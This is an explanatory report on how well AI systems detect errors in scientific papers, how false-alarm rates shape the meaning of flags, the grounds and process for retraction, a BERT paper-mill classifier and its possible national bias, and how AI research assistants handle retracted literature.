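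A year later, Google researchers reported much better results on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them from a single prompt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model repeatedly, found 89.7%. It splits the paper into segments, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and uses web searches to check the combined report. In one pure mathematics paper, on Banach spaces, Gemini alone accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

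Part of the improvement over o3's 21.1% comes from the choice of errors and more lenient marking. Google's team chose the category in which o3 had already done well, and gave credit for any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas SPOT also required the location to match. The newer model's training data may also have included some of the authors' admissions of error.

Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single model call on each arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. That may be true, but their test does not show how many sound papers the same call would have flagged.

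### Errors planted on purpose

Testers can create many cases by planting errors in papers, and they know exactly where each error is. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 rewrite passages in papers from a leading machine-learning conference so that a central claim no longer held. After filtering out trivial edits, they had 713 planted errors. Five models each ranked the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT 5 did best, with the right passage among its first ten guesses 39.1% of the time and among its first three 19.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, at 19.8% with ten guesses. Even when the right passage was among the ten, a human reader might have had to check nine others first.

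Models find more errors when told to look for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. For example, one abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still gave 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when writing an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. They did worse when they could see the figures, and half of the reviews they wrote without seeing any figures described them anyway. Alharbi concludes that current models are unsuitable as screeners, but results from two fairly old open models cannot support such a general claim.

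More capable systems found most of the planted errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, put 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and their GPT-5 checker found 60% of them. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them from a single prompt and 71.6% when run through OpenAIReview, a system that gives the model each paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. The combined reports of six models included 83.3% of the errors, so the models missed different ones.

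Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues published the most detailed comparison, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, in November 2026. They planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints newer than the models' training data. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Long, detailed instructions raised Gemini's score to 37.3% and Claude's to 53.3%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

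The prompt made an even bigger difference with Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs. It found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt and 61.0% with the long, detailed one. It had the same tools both times, but used them to check calculations only with the long prompt. An author who learns that a journal "checks papers with Claude" therefore knows very little about how thorough the check was.

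False statements about cited papers were the hardest errors to find. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It found 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, Skepthical had no such lead.

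The test with the newest models took place in October 2026, when a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 models clinical papers with 14 types of methodological error. The models' detection rates ranged from 53% to 99%, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article on the Russian science site N + 1. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Human reviewers had found about 27%.

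Some of the papers came from an older experiment with 607 human reviewers, so the team added trials published in 2026, which the models were less likely to have memorised. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the answers and may have favoured a model from the same company. The news report also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters when the errors come from a fixed set of types. A reviewer who complained about randomisation, sample size and ethical approval in every trial would find many of the errors without reading closely.

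| Test | Errors | Best result | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues (SPOT) | 91 real, ten fields | o3 | 21.1% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, from SPOT | Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% |
| Xi and colleagues (FLAWS) | 713 planted | GPT 5, ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | GPT-5 checker | 60.0% |
| Alharbi | 145 planted | Two open models, told to cross-check | 22.2% |
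| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight subject areas | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81.1% |
| Гоменюк (Rust's team) | 14 types, clinical papers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% |

### How many of the flags are right

A system that objects to every paper will flag all the flawed ones, and some models come close to doing this. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (April 2026), Thelwall asked three open models whether articles in eight journals from the publisher MDPI contained "clear errors" in their methods. The prompt told the models to leave out anything they were unsure about. Google's Gemma 3 answered yes for 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS did so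 for 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1 for 58% to 86%. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal.

The number of errors in these articles is unknown because Thelwall did not check that they were sound when selecting them. But a manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible complaints, both too complex to settle. Other complaints were wrong or concerned minor errors, such as a missing decimal point.

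Thelwall's main experiment tested whether the models could identify papers that journals had already retracted. Given titles and abstracts but no web access, they failed to identify between 82% and 88% of 161 widely publicised retracted articles. They also wrongly described about one in 900 unretracted articles as retracted when given the full text, sometimes inventing a detailed retraction notice.

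The GPT-5 checker built by Bianchi and colleagues also reported at least one mistake in nearly every paper, 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers. But when the researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, they confirmed 263 (83.2%), so the flag rate alone is not enough to judge a checker. Their system looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and mismatched numbers, and a second model call removed doubtful flags before anyone saw them.

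Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human checkers thought that 86 of the 263 might affect a result or its interpretation. The system put 76 in that category, including 62 of the checkers' 86. However, the checkers were the system's developers, and they sampled only papers in which it had reported a potentially substantive mistake, so its precision may be different for papers in general.

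On average the checker reported 4.66 mistakes per paper. A rough estimate of the true number has to remove the false alarms and add the mistakes it missed:

true mistakes per paper ≈ mistakes reported × precision / sensitivity = 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. The checker also reported more mistakes in newer papers from the NeurIPS conference, rising from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers do not fully explain the rise, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages.

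Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on clean copies of their 30 preprints. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Ambiguous flags did not count as false, so a reader could not rely on all the rest. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged those flags, which may partly explain Skepthical's low overall false-alarm rates of 2.8% and 4.0%.

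People who used such tools generally found them helpful, despite some false claims. Google offered the Paper Assistant Tool to authors before they submitted to two computer science conferences in 2026, STOC and ICML. More than 90% of survey respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. More than a third of the ICML respondents said the tool had found a significant theoretical error, one that took over an hour to fix. Users of OpenAIReview gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike and complained mainly about false positives and nitpicking.

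The number of errors an AI system finds depends on what counts as an error. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped to find 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. According to Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, the project had screened about 50,000 papers only for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text, and the 872 came from a detailed check of 659 papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey reviewed several of the 872 for Durrett. The first alleged error was that a 2015 paper had overstated how well its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and did not consider it an error, even though Torrey had co-authored one of the papers that criticised the claim. Several examples are too few to estimate how many of the 872 were wrongly flagged, but this one shows that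 a difference of interpretation can be counted as a "major error".

Mathematicians agree more easily on what counts as an error. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found one of these in a proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. The sample is tiny and one expert chose the papers, but that expert could check every flag, which most readers of an automated report can't do.

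### When serious errors are rare

Suppose a publisher runs a checker on 10,000 papers, of which 5%, or 500, contain a serious error. The checker catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other papers. It therefore raises 300 true flags and 950 false ones, so only 24% of its flags are right. In general:

positive predictive value = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of papers with a serious error, s is the sensitivity, and f is the share of sound papers that the checker flags. The table changes one input at a time.

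| Change | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 950 | 24% |
| Catches every error | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| Flags 5% of sound papers | 300 | 475 | 39% |
| Flags 1% of sound papers | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| 1% of papers have a serious error | 60 | 990 | 6% |
| 20% of papers have a serious error | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |

Finding a larger share of the errors helps surprisingly little. Even a checker that never missed an error would be wrong about two in three of the papers it flagged, because it would also flag 10% of the 9,500 sound papers. Cutting that false-alarm rate to 1% helps much more. Yet most of the tests above focus on the share of errors found, and several don't include a false-alarm rate.

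The phrase "10% false alarms" can mean that 10% of a checker's flags are wrong, or that the checker flags 10% of sound papers. Under the first meaning, nine flags in ten are correct, but under the second, only about one in four is correct in this example. Zubeldia and colleagues use the first meaning, and the Black Spatula Project's 10% appears to as well, so neither figure can be used as f in the formula. At the rates in the example, a project like YesNoError that checked 37,000 papers would publish about 1,100 true accusations and 3,500 false ones.

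*HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for invented references, and assumes that about 2% of the references at a real conference are invented. At that rate, a tool that caught every invented reference but also flagged 39% of the genuine ones would wrongly flag 19 references for every one it caught. Some small open models flagged more than 95% of all references, so their flags were almost uninformative. One of the better tools, bibtex-updater, wrongly flagged 5% of genuine references in one set and 8% in another. If it catches 80% of the invented ones, between 17% and 24% of its flags are right.

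A checker with many false alarms can still save work. In the first example, someone who reads only the 1,250 flagged papers will find 300 of the 500 serious errors, whereas 1,250 papers chosen at random would contain about 63. The publisher could require a second checker to agree. If the second had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, 180 true flags and 95 false ones would remain, so 65% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two together would miss 320 of the 500 errors. Two language models may misread the same passage in the same way, in which case the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

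The 5% in this example depends on which mistakes the publisher counts as serious. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published. If a quarter of papers had a mistake of that kind, the checker in the example would be right about 67% of the papers it flagged, but many of those flags would be for mistakes that don't change the paper's main finding.

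## Can an automated flag justify a retraction?

An automated flag can justify an investigation but seldom justifies a retraction by itself. COPE's guidelines call for evidence of a specific fault, such as invented data or rigged peer review. Some screening programs point to a fault that an editor can check, such as the same photograph in two unrelated papers. Others report only that a paper resembles known fakes, and honest papers can resemble them too.

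### Grounds for retraction

Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the grounds that COPE has accepted since it revised its guidelines in September 2025:

- clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, or that someone invented or falsified them;
- misrepresentation, such as fraud, identity theft or undisclosed use of AI;
- clear evidence of other misconduct, such as plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research, compromised peer review or a hidden conflict of interest;
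- authorship that nobody can verify, or serious concerns about who is accountable for the work;
- in a systematic review or meta-analysis, conclusions that rely on corrected or retracted papers.

Several of these grounds do not require the findings to be false. By September 2026 the Elsevier journal *Science of the Total Environment* had retracted 165 papers that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). Most were retracted for "suspicious" changes in authorship or for editors' conflicts of interest, and some of those papers may contain good data.

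Undisclosed AI use, as a ground for retraction, could apply to many more papers. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) cites an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, in which only about 0.1% disclosed any use of AI, although many researchers use it. A journal that used an AI-text detector to enforce this ground could retract a great many papers without finding anything wrong with their results.

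### From complaint to notice

A case usually starts when a reader, a whistleblower or a screening program reports a problem. The editor, with help from the publisher's staff, decides whether the concern is credible and asks the authors to explain it, often by sending their original data. The authors' university may also investigate. Under the new guidelines, Retraction Watch reports, editors who are already convinced that a paper is unreliable should not wait for the university or for uncooperative authors. If the inquiry will take several months, the editor should publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

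COPE sets no deadline because cases vary so much. Andrew Grey, a researcher whose complaints have led to many retractions, considers this too vague and thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision. It can now take many months.

COPE's guidelines leave the decision to retract to the editor, partly to limit the influence of business interests, so they do not let software make it. The guidelines are only advice, so a publisher could adopt other rules, but none of the publishers in the cases below reports letting a program retract a paper. According to Blake, over 100 university presses signed a charter in November 2026 that commits them to keeping human judgement central when they use AI.

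An editor's approval is a weak safeguard if the editor has no time to read the papers. Some journals bring in outsiders instead. *Ceramics International* retracted 56 papers in 2026, more than 50 of them at the request of an "impartial field expert" (Retraction Watch, *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns*, 2026). The editor may even be part of the fraud. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) describes fraudsters who impersonate well-known scholars to get onto editorial boards.

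The damage to an author can go beyond the retracted paper. ICMJE advises that if one paper is fraudulent, nobody can assume that the author's earlier work is valid. Editors may ask the author's institution to vouch for that work, or they may retract it or announce that its validity is uncertain. An employer who reads a notice about organised fraud may not check whether the author took part.

### A classifier for paper mills

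Much automated screening looks for the products of paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who want more publications. Mills work quickly and seem to reuse templates, changing only the gene or the type of cancer. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) tested whether a program could recognise such templates from a paper's title and abstract alone.

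They used BERT, a much smaller and older language model than those behind today's chatbots. The examples were 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted and that the Retraction Watch database labels as paper-mill products, plus 2,202 presumably sound papers as controls. The model gives each sentence a probability of coming from a mill and averages these into a score for the paper. The team set the threshold to keep false alarms low, and tested the model on papers it had not seen:

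| Source of the mill papers | Mill papers flagged | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch database | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
| Lists compiled by experts in image manipulation | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers that earlier studies had found suspicious because they named the wrong DNA sequences or unverifiable cell lines. It had no information about those faults, so the result is a fairly good sign that it had learned something about questionable research.

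The team then ran the model on 2.65 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.9%. The share flagged each year rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022, the model also flagged more than a tenth of the papers in the top 10% of journals by impact factor.

### How many of those flags are wrong?

News about the study said that 30% of the model's flags were false positives, which would mean that it wrongly flagged about 78,000 papers. Scancar and colleagues projected that rate from the model's test results and an assumption that 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills, not from an investigation of flagged papers.

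Their assumption can be replaced with something the study did observe, the share of papers that the model flagged. If p is the share of papers from mills, s the share of mill papers that the model catches and f the share of sound papers that it flags, then:

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f, so p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If the false-alarm rate is 4.4%, as in the Retraction Watch test, p is 6.7% and about 41% of the flags are wrong, or 108,000 papers. If the rate is 0.9%, as in the other test, p is 10.4% and 8% of the flags are wrong, or 21,000 papers. The 30% lies between these two results, but a difference of 3.5 percentage points in the false-alarm rate changes the number of wrongly flagged papers fivefold.

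The true rate could also lie outside this range, because the controls were not typical papers. The team chose papers that were very likely to be sound, to avoid including undetected fakes. A third of the controls in the training data came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third came from four prestigious journals, including *Cell*. A further 28% were among the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan. A competent but routine paper from a provincial hospital might look much more like a mill product than any of these.

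### Did the model learn to recognise China?

The model flagged 36% of the cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from American ones. Part of this difference is probably real, since other research also traces many mill papers to China. But only 101 of the 2,202 controls came from Chinese institutions, and all 101 appeared in the four prestigious journals. The training data therefore included many Chinese papers labelled as fake but no ordinary Chinese papers labelled as sound. The model could have learned to treat phrasing common in Chinese papers, or topics prominent in Chinese research such as stomach and liver cancer, as signs of fraud. The Taiwanese controls reduce the risk from phrasing, but they are highly cited papers, so they are not typical either.

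Scancar and colleagues acknowledge the risk but point out that the model wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls. They also note that Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers it missed, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests, which would be unexpected if the model flagged Chinese papers too readily.

Neither point is very reassuring. The controls in the second test also came from the Nordic countries and the four prestigious journals, so the model had few ordinary Chinese papers to flag by mistake. The 47% is a poor comparison because half of the test papers were controls, and few of those were Chinese. Roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must therefore have been Chinese, so even if the model had no national bias, about 90% of the mill papers it missed would have been Chinese.

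The tests do not show how often the model flags honest Chinese papers. Scancar and colleagues suggest that future research could manually verify a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers. Adding those papers to the tests would measure that rate. Until someone does this, an editor should not treat a flag on a Chinese paper as 70% likely to be right.

An editor cannot check the reasons for a flag, because nobody can tell which features of the text BERT responded to. Scancar and colleagues describe the flags as statistical predictions that need further verification, and they do not accuse any author of fraud. Three journals from a major publisher are testing the model on new submissions, where people make every decision and never reject a paper because of a flag alone. The journals do not tell authors about a flag, in case paper mills change their templates, so an honest author cannot respond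 to it.

### Evidence an editor can check

Other screening tools produce evidence that people can examine directly. Image software compares a paper's images with one another and with published ones. Biologists often present results as western blots, in which dark bands show proteins. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026), images from a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats turned up in 23 unrelated papers. Different experiments do not produce identical blots, and a reader can see the match without trusting any program. The journal retracted the 2019 study. But a match does not identify who made the original image, and a single duplicate within one paper may only mean that somebody attached the wrong file.

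Checks on laboratory materials can be just as concrete. A program can search papers for DNA sequences that do not match the gene they are supposed to target, or for cell lines known to be contaminated or misidentified. Such mistakes can undermine a paper's conclusions, but honest researchers make them too, so the errors are better evidence of unreliable findings than of fraud.

Tortured phrases are odd synonyms that writers substitute to get copied text past plagiarism detectors. One physics conference paper had "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" instead of "smart grids" and "smart homes". IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers in 2026 after such phrases drew attention to them (Retraction Watch, *‘Cerebral torment’*, 2026). The phrases suggest somebody disguised the text, but they do not prove the data are false. When Sage retracted 34 papers from an engineering journal in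 August 2026, it listed tortured phrases alongside problems with peer review, manipulated citations and suspected third-party involvement (Retraction Watch, *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired*, 2026).

Publishers retract papers with these phrases at very different rates. The Problematic Paper Screener, a public tool, searches the literature for such papers and tracks their retractions. By September 2026, according to its *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, PLOS had retracted 89 of its 98 such papers (91%), IOP 335 of 438 (76%) and Frontiers 72 of 133 (54%). Some of this gap may arise because some papers are worse than others and publishers do not always record their retractions properly, but an author's chance of retraction probably also depends partly on who published the paper.

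Paper mills often submit a manuscript to several journals at once and take the first acceptance. A single journal can't see this, so publishers share screening tools through the STM Integrity Hub, run by their trade association, which can compare submissions across companies. If the same manuscript turns up at two publishers, somebody has broken the submission rules. That is a good reason to hold the paper back, but the experiment may still be genuine.

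### *Bioengineered*, from signal to notice

The biotechnology journal *Bioengineered*, published by Taylor & Francis, shows how long the path from signal to notice can be.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Staff notice a jump in submissions and many requests to change the list of authors |
| 2021 onwards | The journal investigates hundreds of papers and starts asking authors for raw data |
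| January 2022 to May 2025 | The journal retracts 86 papers |
| March 2025 | Outside researchers report suspicious images in hundreds of papers that carry no warning |
| April 2025 | The company Clarivate drops the journal from its Web of Science index |
| July 2025 | The publisher suspends new submissions; it marks over 1,000 papers as under investigation |
| October 2026 | The journal retracts another 119 papers |

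People recognised the first signal. In *Dealing with the perils of "paper mills"*, an interview on the publisher's website, publishing director Todd Hummel says that earlier experience with mills at other journals had taught staff what such a pattern could mean. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a team led by René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher in the Netherlands, then examined about 900 of the journal's articles and found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter.

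Suspicious images did not lead straight to retraction. Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025) looked at twelve of the retraction notices. All twelve mentioned significant concerns about the data, and eleven added that the authors had not provided original data or other supporting information when the journal asked. The request gave honest authors a chance to clear themselves, but it also put the burden of proof on them. Some of the articles Aquarius examined dated from 2010, and a researcher may have lost files that old. Science Editor lists the loss of data that were available at publication as grounds for an expression of concern. An editor who retracts in such a case needs other evidence that the findings are unreliable.

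Software played a larger part when IOP retracted 350 conference papers in February 2022. An anonymous whistleblower's complaint and tortured phrases found by the Problematic Paper Screener led the publisher to investigate two volumes of proceedings. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022) reports that the investigation found systematic manipulation of the publication process and of citations, and that the conference organisers had no reasonable explanation. Software helped the publisher choose which volumes to investigate, but the case for retraction rested on what the investigation found.

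### Retracting too late and retracting too much

Journals already leave many bad papers unretracted for years. In August 2026 Elsevier said it would "soon" investigate two papers by the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, more than a year after two critics had formally requested their retraction. Two institutions had found Macchiarini guilty of misconduct in related work nearly a decade earlier (Retraction Watch, *Elsevier to ‘soon investigate’ two Macchiarini papers*, 2026). Another journal retracted a liver cancer paper only after it had received nearly 200 citations, although its main cell line was widely known to be faulty (Retraction Watch, *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times*, 2026).

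Fake papers also reach the reviews doctors rely on. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) searched 200,000 systematic reviews and found 299 that had used at least one retracted paper-mill article. That is only 0.15%, but the study could not count fakes that no journal had yet retracted. The reviews cited these articles 385 times, 261 of them before the retraction. Faster retraction might have prevented some of those 261 citations, but not the other 124, which came after the articles were retracted.

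Retracting papers in batches is faster but can include sound papers. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* describes 120 retractions at one Elsevier journal, with notices that cite "systematic, coordinated, and widespread manipulation of the peer-review process". COPE recommends almost the same words for every batch. Because this wording describes the group, readers cannot learn from it whether a particular paper's data are false or whether its authors knew of the manipulation. COPE accepts that innocent authors may have papers retracted, and Retraction Watch reports that COPE now advises editors to offer them a new review before publishing the notices.

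Such an offer makes sense when investigators have shown that a special issue or a conference volume was corrupt. Resemblance to paper-mill text does not prove such corruption. If publishers had retracted every cancer paper that the BERT model flagged, then on the 30% estimate they would have removed 78,000 sound papers, and a disproportionate number might have been Chinese. They would also have had no proper reason to give in the notices, because COPE does not list a similar writing style as grounds for retraction.

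Readers need to know if a paper has a 70% chance of being fake, and COPE says that retraction is not a punishment. But an editor who has found credible evidence of a problem in that paper can warn readers with an expression of concern, which does not declare the findings unreliable. Warnings can also do harm. *Bioengineered* had put "under investigation" notices on more than 1,000 papers in 2025, and the investigation was still going on in November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Any honest authors affected may have spent over a year under suspicion.

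The main obstacle to checking each paper properly is the amount of work. The BERT model flagged 40,293 papers from Springer Nature alone. If staff spent only four hours on each, checking them would take about 160,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work for one person. Publishers will therefore be tempted to decide cases that look easy on the basis of the flag alone. A safer way to save time is to start with flagged papers that also contain a duplicated image or an impossible DNA sequence, because an editor can verify those faults quickly and the authors can see exactly what they have to answer.

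## What happens when AI tools decide how much weight a finding gets?

AI research assistants and clinical question-answering tools change how much a finding counts each time they answer a question, without any decision by an editor or review panel. In tests, models from 2024 and 2025 often drew firmer conclusions than systematic reviews of the same studies, and several tools used retracted papers without a warning. Language models also favour papers that are already popular, although the tools built on them search far more literature than a person could read.

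### How a question becomes an answer

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published a good deal about how its research assistant, Asta, works. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, set out the steps. If a doctor asks Asta whether pelorine lowers blood pressure, the invented Larkfield trial can gain or lose weight at each one:

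1. Asta rewrites the question as two searches. One looks for keywords in about 108 million abstracts, and the other looks for passages with a similar meaning in more than 12 million open-access papers. If Larkfield's journal charges readers, Asta can find the trial only through its abstract.
2. It gathers up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, scores them for shared words and similar meaning, reorders them with a second model and keeps the best 50. The score measures how closely a passage fits the question, so a small trial that happens to use the doctor's words can rank above Larkfield.
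3. A language model picks out the most relevant quotes and sorts them into themed sections. If the quote from Larkfield gives the 10 mmHg reduction and the paper describes its missing data elsewhere, the doctor may never learn about the missing data.
4. The model writes the report and cites papers in support of its claims. In a meta-analysis, Larkfield would supply two thirds of the weight. Here its weight depends on how often and how prominently the text mentions it.

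Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta ten questions about research metrics in October 2025 and repeated them four days later. Asta's reports cited 26 or 27 papers on average, many of them several times. The selection of papers changed noticeably between the two runs, and for one question the number cited rose from 24 to 35. The cited papers also did not match the ones Asta counted as relevant. For one question it counted 25 relevant papers and cited eight, and for another it counted 30 and cited 40. Asta can also cite papers mentioned inside a quote, which may explain some of the extra ones. The test was small and covered a single field, but it suggests that a paper can drop out of an answer for no reason its author could discover.

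### What other tools disclose

Elicit, Consensus and scite draw mainly on abstracts from Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of over 200 million papers, and on the full text of open-access papers, according to HKUST Library's *Trust in AI*. Under agreements with publishers, scite also obtains the sentences in which subscription papers cite other work. Scopus AI uses only abstracts. A tool that uses only abstracts cannot judge most of what RoB 2 covers, such as how the researchers concealed the treatment order.

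Elicit can combine up to 200 papers in one report. It exports its search strategy and a diagram of how many papers it excluded at each stage, in the format systematic reviews use, so readers can check which studies went into the report but not how much each one influenced the wording. Ai2 publishes a running count of the papers Asta cites most, based on 113,000 queries. An author can look up a paper's total but cannot see why a particular answer left it out.

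OpenEvidence serves only health professionals. Many other people probably ask general chatbots medical questions, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025.

### Do models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviews?

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested the last step on its own. They took 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews and turned each into a question, such as whether survival with one treatment is higher than, lower than or the same as with another. They gave 25 models the studies behind each conclusion, as full text where freely available and otherwise as abstracts. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

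DeepSeek V3 matched the reviews on 62.4% of questions, the most of any model, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Three clinicians, who each answered 20 questions and took about ten minutes per question, averaged 72%. Models with medical training did no better than the general models they were based on, and often did worse.

One of the failures involved three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders. None found a significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths, and a model concluded that there was no difference. The Cochrane team pooled the trials and found that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with an interval from 1% to 46%. The model had in effect counted each trial as one vote, which gives small trials too much influence and can miss an effect that no single trial was large enough to detect.

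Models had the most trouble when the right answer was "uncertain". In one example, one of two studies found a significantly higher risk of a complication when patients started HIV drugs early, and a model answered "higher". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the intervals were wide and the people diagnosing the complication knew which treatment each patient had received. Across the whole test, accuracy fell as the reviewers' certainty rating fell. Telling the models to consider each study's design and level of evidence did not solve this problem, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy by nearly 20 points.

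The test probably understates how much caution is lost. When a review concluded that a treatment "may" reduce a risk, the correct answer was "lower", so a model could get full marks while dropping the "may" that signals weak evidence.

Disagreement between studies also seemed to lower accuracy. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the review's conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. But DeepSeek V3 had also classified which answer each study supported. For a question with only one study, classifying the study is nearly the same task as answering the question, so some of the gap comes from the method. When two clinicians classified a sample of the studies, their classifications matched the model's 74% of the time.

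Giving models more context may not correct this kind of error. In the TruMed dataset of 8,531 summaries by 19 models, based on 250 systematic reviews, more context fixed factual mistakes but not mistakes about the direction of an effect. Both tests used models that are now well behind the best. A newer model that can run a meta-analysis in code might avoid the vote-counting error, but it would still have to decide when the result deserves little trust.

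### Retracted papers in the answers

A tool can discount a retracted paper only if it has a record of the retraction, and training data often lack one. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models, contained about 12,200 of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. For 79% of the 145 papers sampled, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. This helps to explain why the offline models tested by Thelwall failed to recognise more than 80% of well-known retracted articles.

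Tools that search the literature can check whether a paper has been retracted, but in 2025 many did not. In September 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on four tools' answers to questions about 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA (a forerunner of Asta's report writer) 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions.

Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine AI tools on 15 retracted papers for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for researchers, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, did not answer all five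 correctly for any paper. SciSpace included eight of the 15 papers in its overviews or article lists without a warning, while Microsoft Copilot included two.

Some of the better scores may be luck, because a tool got credit for leaving out a retracted paper even if it had never found the paper. OpenEvidence, which had data on only some of the papers, did well on the overviews but poorly when asked to identify retracted articles.

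*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test in which three models answered one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT-4o was the best at identifying which article a question was about, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it did not recognise them.

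Asking a model to assess a retracted paper directly did not help either. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall's group had ChatGPT evaluate 217 retracted or publicly questioned articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a concern.

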